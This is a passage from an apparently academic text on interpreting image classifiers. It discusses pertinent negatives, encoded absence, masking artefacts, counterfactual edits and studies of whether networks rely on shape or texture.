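The two classifiers give the same map on the clean 4, even though the first depends on the bar being absent and the second ignores it. Their maps for the same "4" logit differ on a 9, because the bar is present and scores −1 in the first classifier's map.

More masking would not help. All the masked versions of a clean 4 lack the bar, so even the complete table of $2^n$ outputs holds no information about it. Interaction scores, AND–OR terms and minimal sufficient sets have the same limit, since all of them come from masked versions of one picture. (A logical query with a NOT concerns a region that is in the picture and has been hidden.)

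For digits, changing the baseline can reveal the missing bar. Against an all-white image, which is bright where the bar would be, the clean 4 gets contributions of (0, 1), and the black pixels at the top receive the credit. This works because MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so the bar would always appear in about the same place. A single-colour baseline cannot reveal a missing spaniel's snout in this way, because no single colour contains one. Averaging over training photographs would include some snouts, but in different places and mixed with every other difference between the photographs.

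### Pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (*Explanations based on the Missing*, 2018) search directly for the missing strokes. They take the term "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a minimal addition to the input that would change the predicted label. Its counterpart, the pertinent positive, resembles a minimal sufficient set.

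For an image $x$ with label $t$, the search looks for an addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,\max\Big\{z_t(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq t} z_k(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big\} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x+\delta - \mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The first term favours additions that make another class win, and $\kappa$ sets by how much. The next two keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct digits. It reconstructs unfamiliar shapes badly, so this term favours results that look like real digits. The search may only add strokes to the background, never erase them. Without that restriction, it would be close to an ordinary adversarial attack, which makes small changes of any kind to fool a network.

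On MNIST, the method found the horizontal line that turns a 4 into a 9, and a short line at the top that turns a 3 into a 5. The additions changed the label in every case Dhurandhar and colleagues tested, but this mainly shows that the optimisation worked, because the method selects only from additions that change the label. The researchers also asked experts to judge explanations for 45 company invoices that a network had sorted by risk of fraud. The experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives.

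A pertinent negative differs from a region with a negative score. In one of the 4s, the missing top bar is a pertinent negative, which counts in favour of "4" because its absence keeps the digit from being a 9. Another method gave a negative score to a small curve at the upper left of that digit, a stroke that is present and counts against "4". The search for pertinent negatives reports only the nearest alternative. One medium-risk invoice could have moved to either low or high risk, but the method reported only the change that led to high risk because it was smaller. Dhurandhar and colleagues think pertinent negatives are most useful for similar classes, since an explanation of why a picture shows a microwave and not an aeroplane could list an overwhelming number of missing things.

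The approach requires a definition of an empty pixel. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as empty and any move away from it as an addition. In a photograph of a black dog on grass, that value might be green, so the method would treat the dog as an addition and the grass as empty, even if the classifier relies on the grass. Pixel values alone also don't identify what was added, since a black patch could be a nose, a shadow or a tyre. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) argues that moving away from one pixel value can produce unrealistic colour images. It redefines an addition as introducing a recognisable concept without deleting any already there. This is closer to what people mean by a missing feature, but someone must first supply or learn a list of concepts, and the explanation cannot include a concept outside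 that list.

### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, drop the idea of an empty pixel and define absence by its effect on a unit. A unit is one of the network's internal detectors or one of its outputs. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in the image and 0 if it is absent, with everything else held fixed. Unit $j$ encodes the absence of the concept in the context of $x$ if

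$$f_j(x, C=1) < f_j(x, C=0)$$

In other words, adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. By this definition, the "4" logit above encodes the absence of the top bar.

A simple circuit can do this. The unit needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and some positive drive that activates it when the concept is missing. For example,

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 \cdot \text{setter ears} - 1.5 \cdot \text{spaniel snout})$$

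has an activation of 2 if the image has setter ears alone and 0.5 if it also has a spaniel snout. Without the ears, the ReLU returns 0 whether or not the snout is there, so the missing snout has no effect. The drive can also come from a constant added to the unit or from an average over the previous layer. In those cases, the unit can be active on an image with no particular concept in it.

The idea comes partly from a standard model of fruit fly motion vision, the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, in which a cell responds to rightward motion and subtracts leftward motion. The subtraction distinguishes a scene moving to the right from an approaching predator, which causes motion in several directions at once. Hesse and colleagues built a small network with this subtraction. For a sequence with only rightward motion, Integrated Gradients highlighted that motion but did not show that leftward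 motion would have lowered the output.

### Non-target attribution and minimisation

Hesse and colleagues propose two small changes to existing tools. One is *non-target attribution*, which explains the "4" output on pictures of other classes, as in the right-hand column of the digit table, rather than on a picture of a 4 as an ordinary attribution map does. With enough of these pictures, some should contain the concept whose absence supports a "4", and that concept will get a negative score. The map must keep its signs, because absolute values would make the concept look like support for the class.

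The second change concerns feature visualisation, which normally looks for images that activate a unit most strongly. Such images tend to exclude anything that suppresses the unit. Hesse and colleagues instead look for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z_j(x)$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's value before its ReLU. After the ReLU, strong suppression and simple inactivity would both be zero. One can generate such an image from noise or, as in most of their experiments, search a collection for the patches with the lowest values.

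They concede that neither calculation is new. Adversarial attacks already use gradients for the wrong class, and earlier feature visualisation work also minimised activations. Their contribution is to interpret the results as evidence of absences.

Both tools were tested on a two-layer network trained to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Each 32 × 32 image had between 8 and 12 red, blue or purple pixels on black, and half of the images also had one green pixel. A unit that responds to red and blue raised the "no green" output through a positive weight, and a unit that responds to green lowered it through a negative weight. The ordinary map for "no green" highlighted only red and blue pixels, so a reader could easily conclude that the network recognises the class by those pixels, although they appear in both classes. On an image with a green pixel, the non-target map gave that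 pixel a negative score. The patch that activated the "no green" output least was also green.

### Inserting suppressive patches

To look for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues found the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before classification. They pasted a 48 × 48 patch into a random corner of each image. The patch was either random, among those that activated the channel most, or among the eight that activated it least. The random patches showed how much of the drop in activation came from covering a corner and adding an unnatural edge.

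| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a patch covering less than 5% of the picture removed about two thirds of the average activation, while a random patch removed a tenth. The shifts in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were much smaller, but they were measured differently and are not directly comparable. The transformer's summary token, which normally carries the result to the classification step, hardly reacted to patches in a corner, so Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest value among all the tokens instead. This value is suited to detecting local drops but is a weaker measure of the overall activation.

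The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absence is a systematic property of these networks, but their test was likely to give a positive result. They searched the validation images for the patches with the lowest responses, and a channel with both positive and negative weights will almost always respond less to some patch than to a random one. The experiment adds evidence that these patches still suppress the channel when placed in a different image, which was not guaranteed.

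It is less clear how much of the suppression reaches the prediction. With larger patches of 64 × 64 pixels, the average activations of VGG19 and ResNet-50 fell below zero, so the measurements must include negative values that a ReLU would later remove or reduce. Hesse and colleagues therefore separately tested images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. For each image, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches near the border. This changed the predicted label in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches.

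Most of that difference comes from the evidence that a patch showing another dog adds for that dog, not from suppression. When the researchers allowed activations only to decrease, the label changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. They call this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches for only one channel. It is still the better measure of how much absent features matter on ImageNet, and it is much smaller than the drop in activations would suggest.

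In three ResNet-50 examples, a channel that supported one class was suppressed by image patches from similar classes. A channel that supports "Border collie" responded least to parts of a Leonberger, another long-haired dog. This would make sense for telling breeds apart, because it helps to rule out a close alternative. However, the researchers hand-picked three patches from the eight with the lowest responses for each channel to make the pictures easier to interpret. For two of the channels, the full set of eight contained several unrelated concepts.

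### Removing a shortcut from skin-lesion images

A missing concept can also be a shortcut. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Hesse and colleagues made this bias complete by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained three versions of a ResNet-50 variant:

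- one without any correction;
- one with "presence debiasing", an existing technique that penalises attribution to the patch in the map for "benign";
- one with their "presence and absence debiasing", which also penalises attribution to the patch in the non-target map for "malignant".

The third version minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\left(\frac{A_{\text{benign}}(P)}{|P|} + \frac{A_{\text{malignant}}(P)}{|P|}\right)$$

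where $A_c(P)$ is the size of the attribution for class $c$ inside the patch and $|P|$ is the patch's area. Presence debiasing keeps only the first fraction and doubles its weight, so that the total strength of the penalty is comparable. The table shows accuracy on new images, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions | Malignant lesions with a patch |
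|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Presence | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The first three columns are averages over benign and malignant lesions. The last column covers only the malignant lesions in the inverted test, where the patches are on the wrong class. Without debiasing, the classifier got almost everything wrong in that test. Presence debiasing raised its average accuracy to 0.41, but it still labelled 83% of malignant lesions with a patch as benign. It had learned not to use the patch as support for "benign", but the patch still lowered the output for "malignant". Penalising both maps raised the average accuracy to 0.59.

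Hesse and colleagues say that their method removed the bias because accuracy without patches matched the 0.81 of a network trained on unbiased images, but accuracy on images without patches doesn't show how the classifier reacts to a patch. For malignant lesions, accuracy was only 0.43 with a patch, compared with 0.88 without. Some of that drop may have occurred because no malignant lesion had a patch in the training images. Accuracy for benign lesions was higher with a patch, at 0.91 compared with 0.74 without. Both differences are consistent with a classifier that still uses the patch, though much less than before.

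The benefit of the second penalty also varied. For a vision transformer, it raised accuracy in the inverted test only from 0.56 to 0.60. When only half of the training images followed the bias, the gain was larger, from 0.46 to 0.64.

The pneumothorax detector could fail in the same way. Suppose it has separate outputs for "pneumothorax" and "healthy", and engineers train only the "pneumothorax" output to ignore the drain. A drain could still lower the "healthy" output, so untreated patients would look healthier than treated ones. Auditors who checked only the attribution map for "pneumothorax" would miss this.

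### When suppression counts as an absence

The definition of encoded absence is broad because Hesse and colleagues allow a concept to be any family of image patterns with a common effect on a unit, even if people have no name for it. Any negative weight that an image can activate may therefore encode an absence. A "4" output might encode the absence of a top bar, but also the absence of many scribbles that never occur in practice.

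Some of the absences that a network encodes don't distinguish the classes. In the green-pixel experiment, the "green" output had also learned a negative weight for red and blue pixels, although their number didn't differ between the classes. The output therefore encoded the absence of red pixels, but it would be misleading to say that the network recognises green images by their lack of red.

At the output layer, there is also an ambiguity that no experiment on the label can resolve. Compare two classifiers that only choose between "4" and "9":

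| Classifier | Logit for "4" | Logit for "9" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | stem − 2 · bar | stem − 1 | 1 − 2 · bar |
| Second | stem | stem − 1 + 2 · bar | 1 − 2 · bar |

The second classifier adds 2 · bar to both logits of the first. The difference between the logits stays the same, so the two classifiers give the same labels and probabilities for every image. But only the first classifier's "4" logit encodes the absence of the bar. In the second, the bar is just evidence for "9". The missing bar is a pertinent negative in both, since adding it to the image changes the label.

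With the skin lesions also, if the label goes to the higher of the two outputs, "a patch supports benign" and "a patch counts against malignant" can describe the same behaviour. This helps explain why correcting one output was not enough. It also suggests penalising the patch's effect on the difference between the outputs, which would use one map to cover both raising the benign output and lowering the malignant one, though Hesse and colleagues don't report trying this.

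A negative weight alone does not seem enough to explain a decision. The concept should also occur in realistic images, and adding it to the kind of image being explained should lower the class's lead over other classes. If the concept's absence is also meant to be informative, the concept should be more common in other classes. A spaniel's snout would meet these conditions for "Irish setter" if adding it lowered the setter's lead over the spaniel, but most patterns that suppress a channel would not meet them.

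Hesse and colleagues acknowledge several practical limits. The extra maps roughly doubled the computation needed for the skin-lesion experiment, and the computation grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet, they suggest finding suppressive patches first and computing non-target maps only for the photographs those patches come from. When a unit responds to several concepts, it may be better to study combinations of units. With some activation functions, such as tanh, a large negative value can indicate that a concept is present, so the lowest activations don't necessarily mean that it is absent.

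They also warn that a negative score in a non-target map doesn't prove that the model encodes an absence, because attribution maps are noisy. In their ImageNet experiment, the total negative attribution was 178 on images containing suppressive patches, compared with 112 on random images. A more direct test is to add the concept to an image of the class and measure the output. When they added a colourful patch to images of malignant lesions, the average "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73. However, the patch inevitably hid part of the original photograph as well as adding the concept.

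## Testing a proposed rule by editing images

Adding a colourful patch to photographs of malignant lesions tests a prediction about one feature. Testing a rule about two features requires images with each feature alone and both together, because the rule also predicts the effect of combining them. Attribution maps, interaction scores and sufficient sets can suggest the features and some candidate rules, and edited images can then show which of those rules are wrong.

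### From a map to an experiment

Suppose the attribution map for a photograph of a dog is bright over the snout and the collar. A test has to start from a falsifiable claim, such as "in photographs of dogs seen from the side, the 'dog' logit is high only if both the snout and the collar are visible". This claim specifies the features, the output and the range of images. The experimenter then lists rival rules, works out which edits would give different logits under each rule, makes those edits on new photographs and compares the results with the predictions. The photograph that suggested the rule is a poor test of it, because the two regions may have scored highly for reasons specific to that picture.

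Each of the two features can be present or absent, so every photograph needs four versions. The table shows invented mean logits for "dog" under four rules. The last column gives the interaction calculated from the four means.

| Rule | Neither | Snout only | Collar only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5 | 3.7 |
| OR | 1 | 5 | 4.9 | 5.1 | −3.8 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
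| Snout and not collar | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | −3.8 |

The interaction is the same for OR and for "snout and not collar", so the four means are worth reporting separately. Leaving out any one version would also make some pair of rules look alike:

| Version left out | Rules that would look alike |
|---|---|
| Neither | OR, and a classifier whose logit is 5 whether or not it sees a snout or collar |
| Snout only | AND, and a classifier that uses only the snout |
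| Collar only | OR, and a classifier that uses only the snout |
| Both | "Snout and not collar", and a classifier that uses only the snout |

Making all four versions from the same photograph keeps the pose, background and lighting constant. The interaction is still noisier than the effect of a single edit because it combines four outputs instead of two. If each version's logit has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation is 1.4 for the difference between two versions and 2 for the interaction. With 100 photographs, the standard error of the mean interaction is 0.2, so an interaction of 3.7 is easily distinguished from 0. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level requires about 125 photographs.

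Means can also hide differences between photographs. If the classifier follows the AND rule on half of the photographs and the OR rule on the other half, the four means are 1, 3.1, 3 and 5.05, almost the same as for a sum. The interactions for individual photographs would reveal the mixture by clustering around 3.7 and −3.8 instead of 0. One could then look for differences between the two groups, such as breed or camera angle.

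Several controls help separate the effect of a feature from the effect of editing. Changing an equally large piece of background shows how much the logit moves when neither feature changes. The version with both features should also be edited, for example by removing the collar and painting it back, so that all four versions carry traces of editing. People who don't know the hypothesis can check that the collar is gone and that the rest of the dog looks the same. Adding a collar to dogs without one should have about the opposite effect of removing it from dogs that wear one.

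Natural images can sometimes fill the four cells. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier that might recognise polar bears by the snow around them, and suggest testing it on pictures of only snow or only a bear. For the pneumothorax detector, hospital archives hold X-rays of untreated patients, who have air but no drain, and of patients whose lung has healed but who still have a drain. These images contain no editing artefacts, but the groups may differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients are. Edited X-rays should differ only in the chosen feature, but the edit may leave traces. If the two kinds of test agree, the result is much more convincing than either alone.

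### How the edit itself misleads

Removing a region always puts something else in its place. Dabkowski and Gal point out that filling a gap with plain green may add evidence for grass, and so raise the probability of "giraffe" if giraffes often appear on grass. The outline of the gap can also affect the prediction. In their example, a mask makes changes that are almost invisible to people but stop a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. An ordinary square mask is unlikely to do this, but a program that searches for the most damaging mask may find one that does. To make such masks less likely, they favour smooth masks and switch at random between a blurred fill and a noisy, randomly coloured one.

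Dabkowski and Gal test whether a region is sufficient by cropping the image instead of masking it. They give the classifier only the smallest rectangle that contains the region. But the rectangle usually includes some of the surroundings, and stretching it to the network's input size changes the object's scale and proportions.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how strongly ordinary masks affect predictions. They removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet images, painting the squares black for a convolutional ResNet-50 and deleting the corresponding patches for a small vision transformer.

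When the researchers blacked out half of each picture at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A black-and-white grid looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the mask. Its label also changed quickly when the researchers first removed the squares that looked least important. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, the new labels had little to do with the original object. The transformer usually kept its label or changed to a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

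Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias, and it can make a classifier appear to follow a rule that it doesn't. Suppose a classifier ignores both the snout and the collar and gives every dog a logit of 5, but the logit falls to 1 if any part of the picture is black. The logit is then 1 when either or both regions are masked and 5 when neither is, which is the pattern an AND rule would produce. Blacking out some background reveals the mistake, because the logit falls to 1 even though both features are still visible.

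The bias also affects methods that turn masked outputs into scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight mask colours. For the ResNet, the sets of highest-scoring regions agreed between colours hardly more than random sets would. They then removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the label changed. The ResNet's own explanations did no better than random ones or those computed for the transformer, while the transformer's own explanations did best on the transformer. When masking alone disrupts a model's predictions this much, a removal test can't show which explanation is right.

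The researchers found the same general pattern with other convolutional networks, with grey or random colours, and with irregular regions instead of squares. Larger patches reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Retraining the ResNet on images with half the patches missing largely solved the problem, but the retrained network may follow a different rule from the original.

Deleting patches from a transformer's input is a better test than painting them black, but it isn't necessarily neutral. The remaining patches keep their position encodings, so the network could still respond to the shape of the deleted region. An unchanged label also doesn't prove that the deletion was harmless, because the evidence for the label may be spread over many patches.

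### Choosing a replacement

Blurring keeps the overall colours and avoids the hard edges of a black square. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the ResNet's missingness bias, but people could still roughly recognise objects in completely blurred pictures. Dabkowski and Gal note that blur removes little evidence from scenes with few fine details, such as seashores and mountains. If the output stays high after the collar is blurred, the classifier may not need the collar, or it may still detect it through the blur. Blur can therefore hide a classifier's reliance on a region, while black masks can exaggerate it.

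Inpainting fills the gap with content that a program predicts from the surrounding pixels. Yi and colleagues used it to compute their maps. It suits optional features like a collar, since the program can continue the fur underneath. A snout is harder to remove, because a good program may predict one from the rest of the head and paint it back. If it doesn't, the result is a dog without a snout, which is unlike anything in the training data. For the "collar only" version, a photograph of a dog with its snout behind a fence post might work better, although the post adds a new feature.

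Geiger and colleagues' results with generated healthy images suggest that realistic replacements help in medicine, but their comparison didn't test whether the images revealed the right rule.

Pasting in a patch is useful for adding a feature because the experimenter knows exactly what the patch contains. The patch also covers part of the picture and has visible edges, which can themselves change the classifier's output. Random patches like those of Hesse and colleagues can measure this side effect only if they resemble the real patch in size, position and contrast.

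Generative editing changes a feature and redraws the rest of the picture to match. It can remove a dog's collar and leave a natural-looking image with no visible edges. But the program may also change other things, so the experimenter no longer knows exactly what the edit changed.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a picture might look if the classifier gave a different answer. Many programs make these images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them apart from real ones.

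In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) combine a GAN with patch insertion. For every pair of classes, they train a CycleGAN, which learns to translate images of one class into the other without matched image pairs. They keep a translated image only if the classifier gives the new class a score of at least 0.8. They then use an attribution map, with the translated image as its baseline, to find the regions where the change matters most.

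The GAN is trained independently of the classifier, so some of its changes may be irrelevant to the classifier's decision. Eckstein and colleagues therefore copy the highlighted regions of the real image back into the translated one:

$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = m\, x_{\text{real}} + (1-m)\, x_{\text{translated}}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the copied regions and 0 elsewhere. If copying a small region restores the original class, that region is enough to reverse the translation. A map's score is the area under the curve of recovered output against mask size, which is high when small regions restore most of the output. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, an artificial dataset and biological images that human experts can't classify. On all three, maps that compared the two images highlighted more discriminative regions than ordinary attribution maps.

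This test is objective because it relies only on the classifier's output, but it doesn't establish what a region means to a person. A changed label is also no evidence by itself, because the method discards translations that fail the 0.8 threshold. The hybrids can easily be extended to a two-feature experiment, though. Copying back region A, region B, both or neither gives four images, and the baseline is a plausible member of another class instead of a black picture. Eckstein and colleagues search for small masks and don't describe this use.

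#### Medical images

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues used a GAN called StylEx to study classifiers for eight tasks. The tasks included detecting cataracts and low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye, smoking and high blood pressure from pictures of the retina, and abnormalities from chest X-rays.

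StylEx is trained to reproduce both the original image and the classifier's response to it, so its internal controls should include features that matter to the classifier. The researchers adjusted one control at a time, up and down, and selected those that changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in the largest share of images. They then showed the edited images to a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists. An ophthalmologist judged the eye images, and a cardiothoracic radiologist judged the X-rays.

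Some of the controls matched known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart or the spokes of a cataract. Others suggested that the classifiers were using shortcuts. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and was also associated with a higher predicted probability that the person was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected the prediction of "abnormal", although the paper is inconsistent about whether the effect came from overexposure or underexposure. The panel suggested that sicker patients are more often X-rayed with portable machines, which vary more in exposure.

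The panel proposed these explanations after seeing the results, so they are hypotheses. For example, a raised collarbone on an X-ray is a sign of a portable machine, and the panel expected Black patients to have more portable X-rays because they are more often in hospital. But a raised collarbone lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. The researchers then suggested that the training data might contain an unusual mix of patients. This may be true, but it needs a separate test because the researchers could have explained either result.

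Lang and colleagues state that their method wasn't designed to assess causality. The edits show that changing a StylEx control changes the classifier's output, but not that eyeliner has anything to do with blood. They also don't fully establish that the visible eyeliner caused the change, because StylEx learns from the classifier's responses and a control could also alter faint patterns that people overlook. Photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would test its effect more directly.

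According to *TACE* (2024), StylEx often changes the shape of the organ itself in medical images, although a counterfactual should make only the smallest meaningful change. Lang and colleagues report that large changes can look unrealistic and that experts couldn't interpret some of the edits. They also say that the method works best on standardised images and can perform poorly when backgrounds and poses vary, as they do in most photographs of dogs.

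We also learn little from the study about how the classifiers combine features, because the researchers changed each feature separately. For low haemoglobin, another control made the blood vessels on the white of the eye less prominent, a known sign of the condition, and this raised the predicted probability. Testing this control and eyeliner in every combination would show whether the classifier adds their effects, treats either as sufficient, or uses one only when the other is present. To avoid unrealistic edits, the researchers discarded controls that moved the prediction in opposite directions, but this filter may also have removed features whose effect reverses with context.

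### Texture or shape?

Research on whether image classifiers rely more on texture or shape shows how much a conclusion can depend on the edit. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures, covering 16 classes, that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and fine patterns of another. The four convolutional networks in the study had all classified the source images correctly.

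When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50's answers did so only 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks also chose texture more often than shape. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its share of shape decisions rose to 81%, so the preference for texture came from the training data and not just from the network's design.

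Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. They didn't rely on those results, because the networks might have failed only because the drawings were so unlike the training photographs. They used the mixed pictures to reduce this problem.

#### Preference and reliance

An image with two conflicting features shows which feature determines the label, but not whether that feature is necessary. Suppose a class's logit is 5 if its texture is present, 4 if only its shape is present and 0 otherwise. This classifier labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant", and its label follows texture in every such conflict. But it still labels an image "cat" when only the cat's shape is present, because the cat logit is 4 and the other logits are 0. Texture is therefore not necessary, and the classifier follows an OR rule in which either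 feature is enough.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how much classifiers relied on each kind of feature by suppressing one kind at a time. They also criticised the mixed pictures because the added textures contained colours and pieces of shape, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants had also chosen their answers from icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

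The new experiment used 50 images from each of 16 classes. To suppress texture, the researchers applied a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves edges. To suppress shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from written class names. The table shows accuracy on the edited images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

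| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance. But ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Even within ImageNet, networks didn't rely more on local shape than on texture for about 12% of classes. Zebras and spider's webs were among the classes with unusually low reliance on local shape.

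Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and note that it can contain small shapes, as a picture of many bottles does. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape could therefore count as texture under this definition.

Shuffling also adds artificial lines where the squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same lines on the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the score of the basic ResNet-50 to 0.54, while shuffling reduced it to 0.07. They correctly conclude that the lines don't explain the whole effect, but the lines could account for about half of it at this grid size. Not all of that half is an artefact, because the lines also interrupt some real edges. For ConvNeXtV2, the score was still 0.91 with the lines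 alone, so shuffling can be a reasonable test for some networks but a poor one for others.

#### Later attempts to make the comparison fair

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues found further problems with the mixed pictures. When convolutional networks could choose from all of their usual labels, they named the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. When the researchers restricted the choice of labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. This change raised shape's share of the matching answers from 16% to 40%, although the pictures and networks were the same. The share also doesn't show how well a network recognises either feature, because 8% and 2% give the same share as 80% and 20%.

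Their replacement uses separate pictures of clear shapes, such as an hourglass, and clear textures, such as brain coral. It scores a network by how high the right label ranks among all labels. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the mixed pictures. People also agreed much more about the new textures. However, the shapes and textures come from different classes, which the researchers chose because they are easy to recognise. The result therefore shows that the network can use both kinds of feature, but not how it weighs them when it classifies an ordinary photo of a cat.

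In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues shifted the conclusion back towards texture in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argue that a larger loss of accuracy may only mean that one edit destroyed more information than the other. On Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. However, these percentages aren't on a common scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues show that moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measures, even though the object is just as easy to recognise.

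They instead estimate how much each edit blurs the differences between classes. They describe every image by a fixed set of simple features and calculate the ratio $J$ of the spread between classes to the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. It is 0 if the classes are as easy to separate as before. The researchers suppressed texture with ordinary blur and shape by warping the picture, then compared accuracy at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks did worse with blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

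The study also used different edits, which may have contributed to the reversal along with matching the damage. Before any matching, with each edit at one representative strength, four of the five convolutional networks already did worse with blur. Warping avoids the lines that shuffling creates, and the blur removed some shape by weakening edges. Repeating the matched comparison with shuffled squares would help separate these explanations.

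The index is also uncertain because the researchers fitted it to the same 800 original images that they used to calculate $J_{\text{original}}$, with up to 512 numbers per image. Such a fit can separate the original classes partly by chance, which would exaggerate the damage from any edit, possibly by different amounts for blur and warping. Jiang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that matching doesn't make the edits identical, and that their conclusion depends on the edits, networks, images and simple features they chose.

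| Study | Edit | Result for a ResNet-50 with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Shape of one class, texture of another | Chose texture in 78% of matching answers |
| Burgert and colleagues | Smoothing or shuffled squares | Kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, 28% without local shape |
| Kim and colleagues | Separate pictures of shapes and textures | Texture made up 0.49 of the combined score |
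| Jiang, Luo and colleagues | Blur or warping | Lower accuracy with blur at similar SDI |

These results can all be correct, because each describes the response to a different change. None of the main results shows how a network combines texture with shape. An additional experiment by Burgert and colleagues comes closest, because it suppressed both features together while leaving colour in place. With the original images and the separate edits, this covers all four combinations of shape and texture being kept or suppressed. Accuracy almost disappeared when only colour was left, so the network needs at least one of the other two features. The researchers used the results to rank the features and didn't calculate whether the effects of shape and texture add up, whether either feature can replace the other, or whether they work only together.

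## Checking explanations against known rules and internal units

The studies of texture and shape disagree partly because nobody knows in advance which rule an ImageNet network follows. Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling images according to a rule they choose and checking explanations against that rule. They can also examine the weights between a network's units, which show how it builds one pattern from others.

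Such checks are necessary because a map that looks right is weak evidence of how the classifier decides. People tend to accept a map that covers the dog in a photograph because they would have looked at the dog too, which *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) describes as confirmation bias. Even a precise outline of the object is not necessarily correct, because the classifier may also use the background, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes. A simple edge filter would also trace the dog without using the classifier.

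### The planted rule and the learned rule

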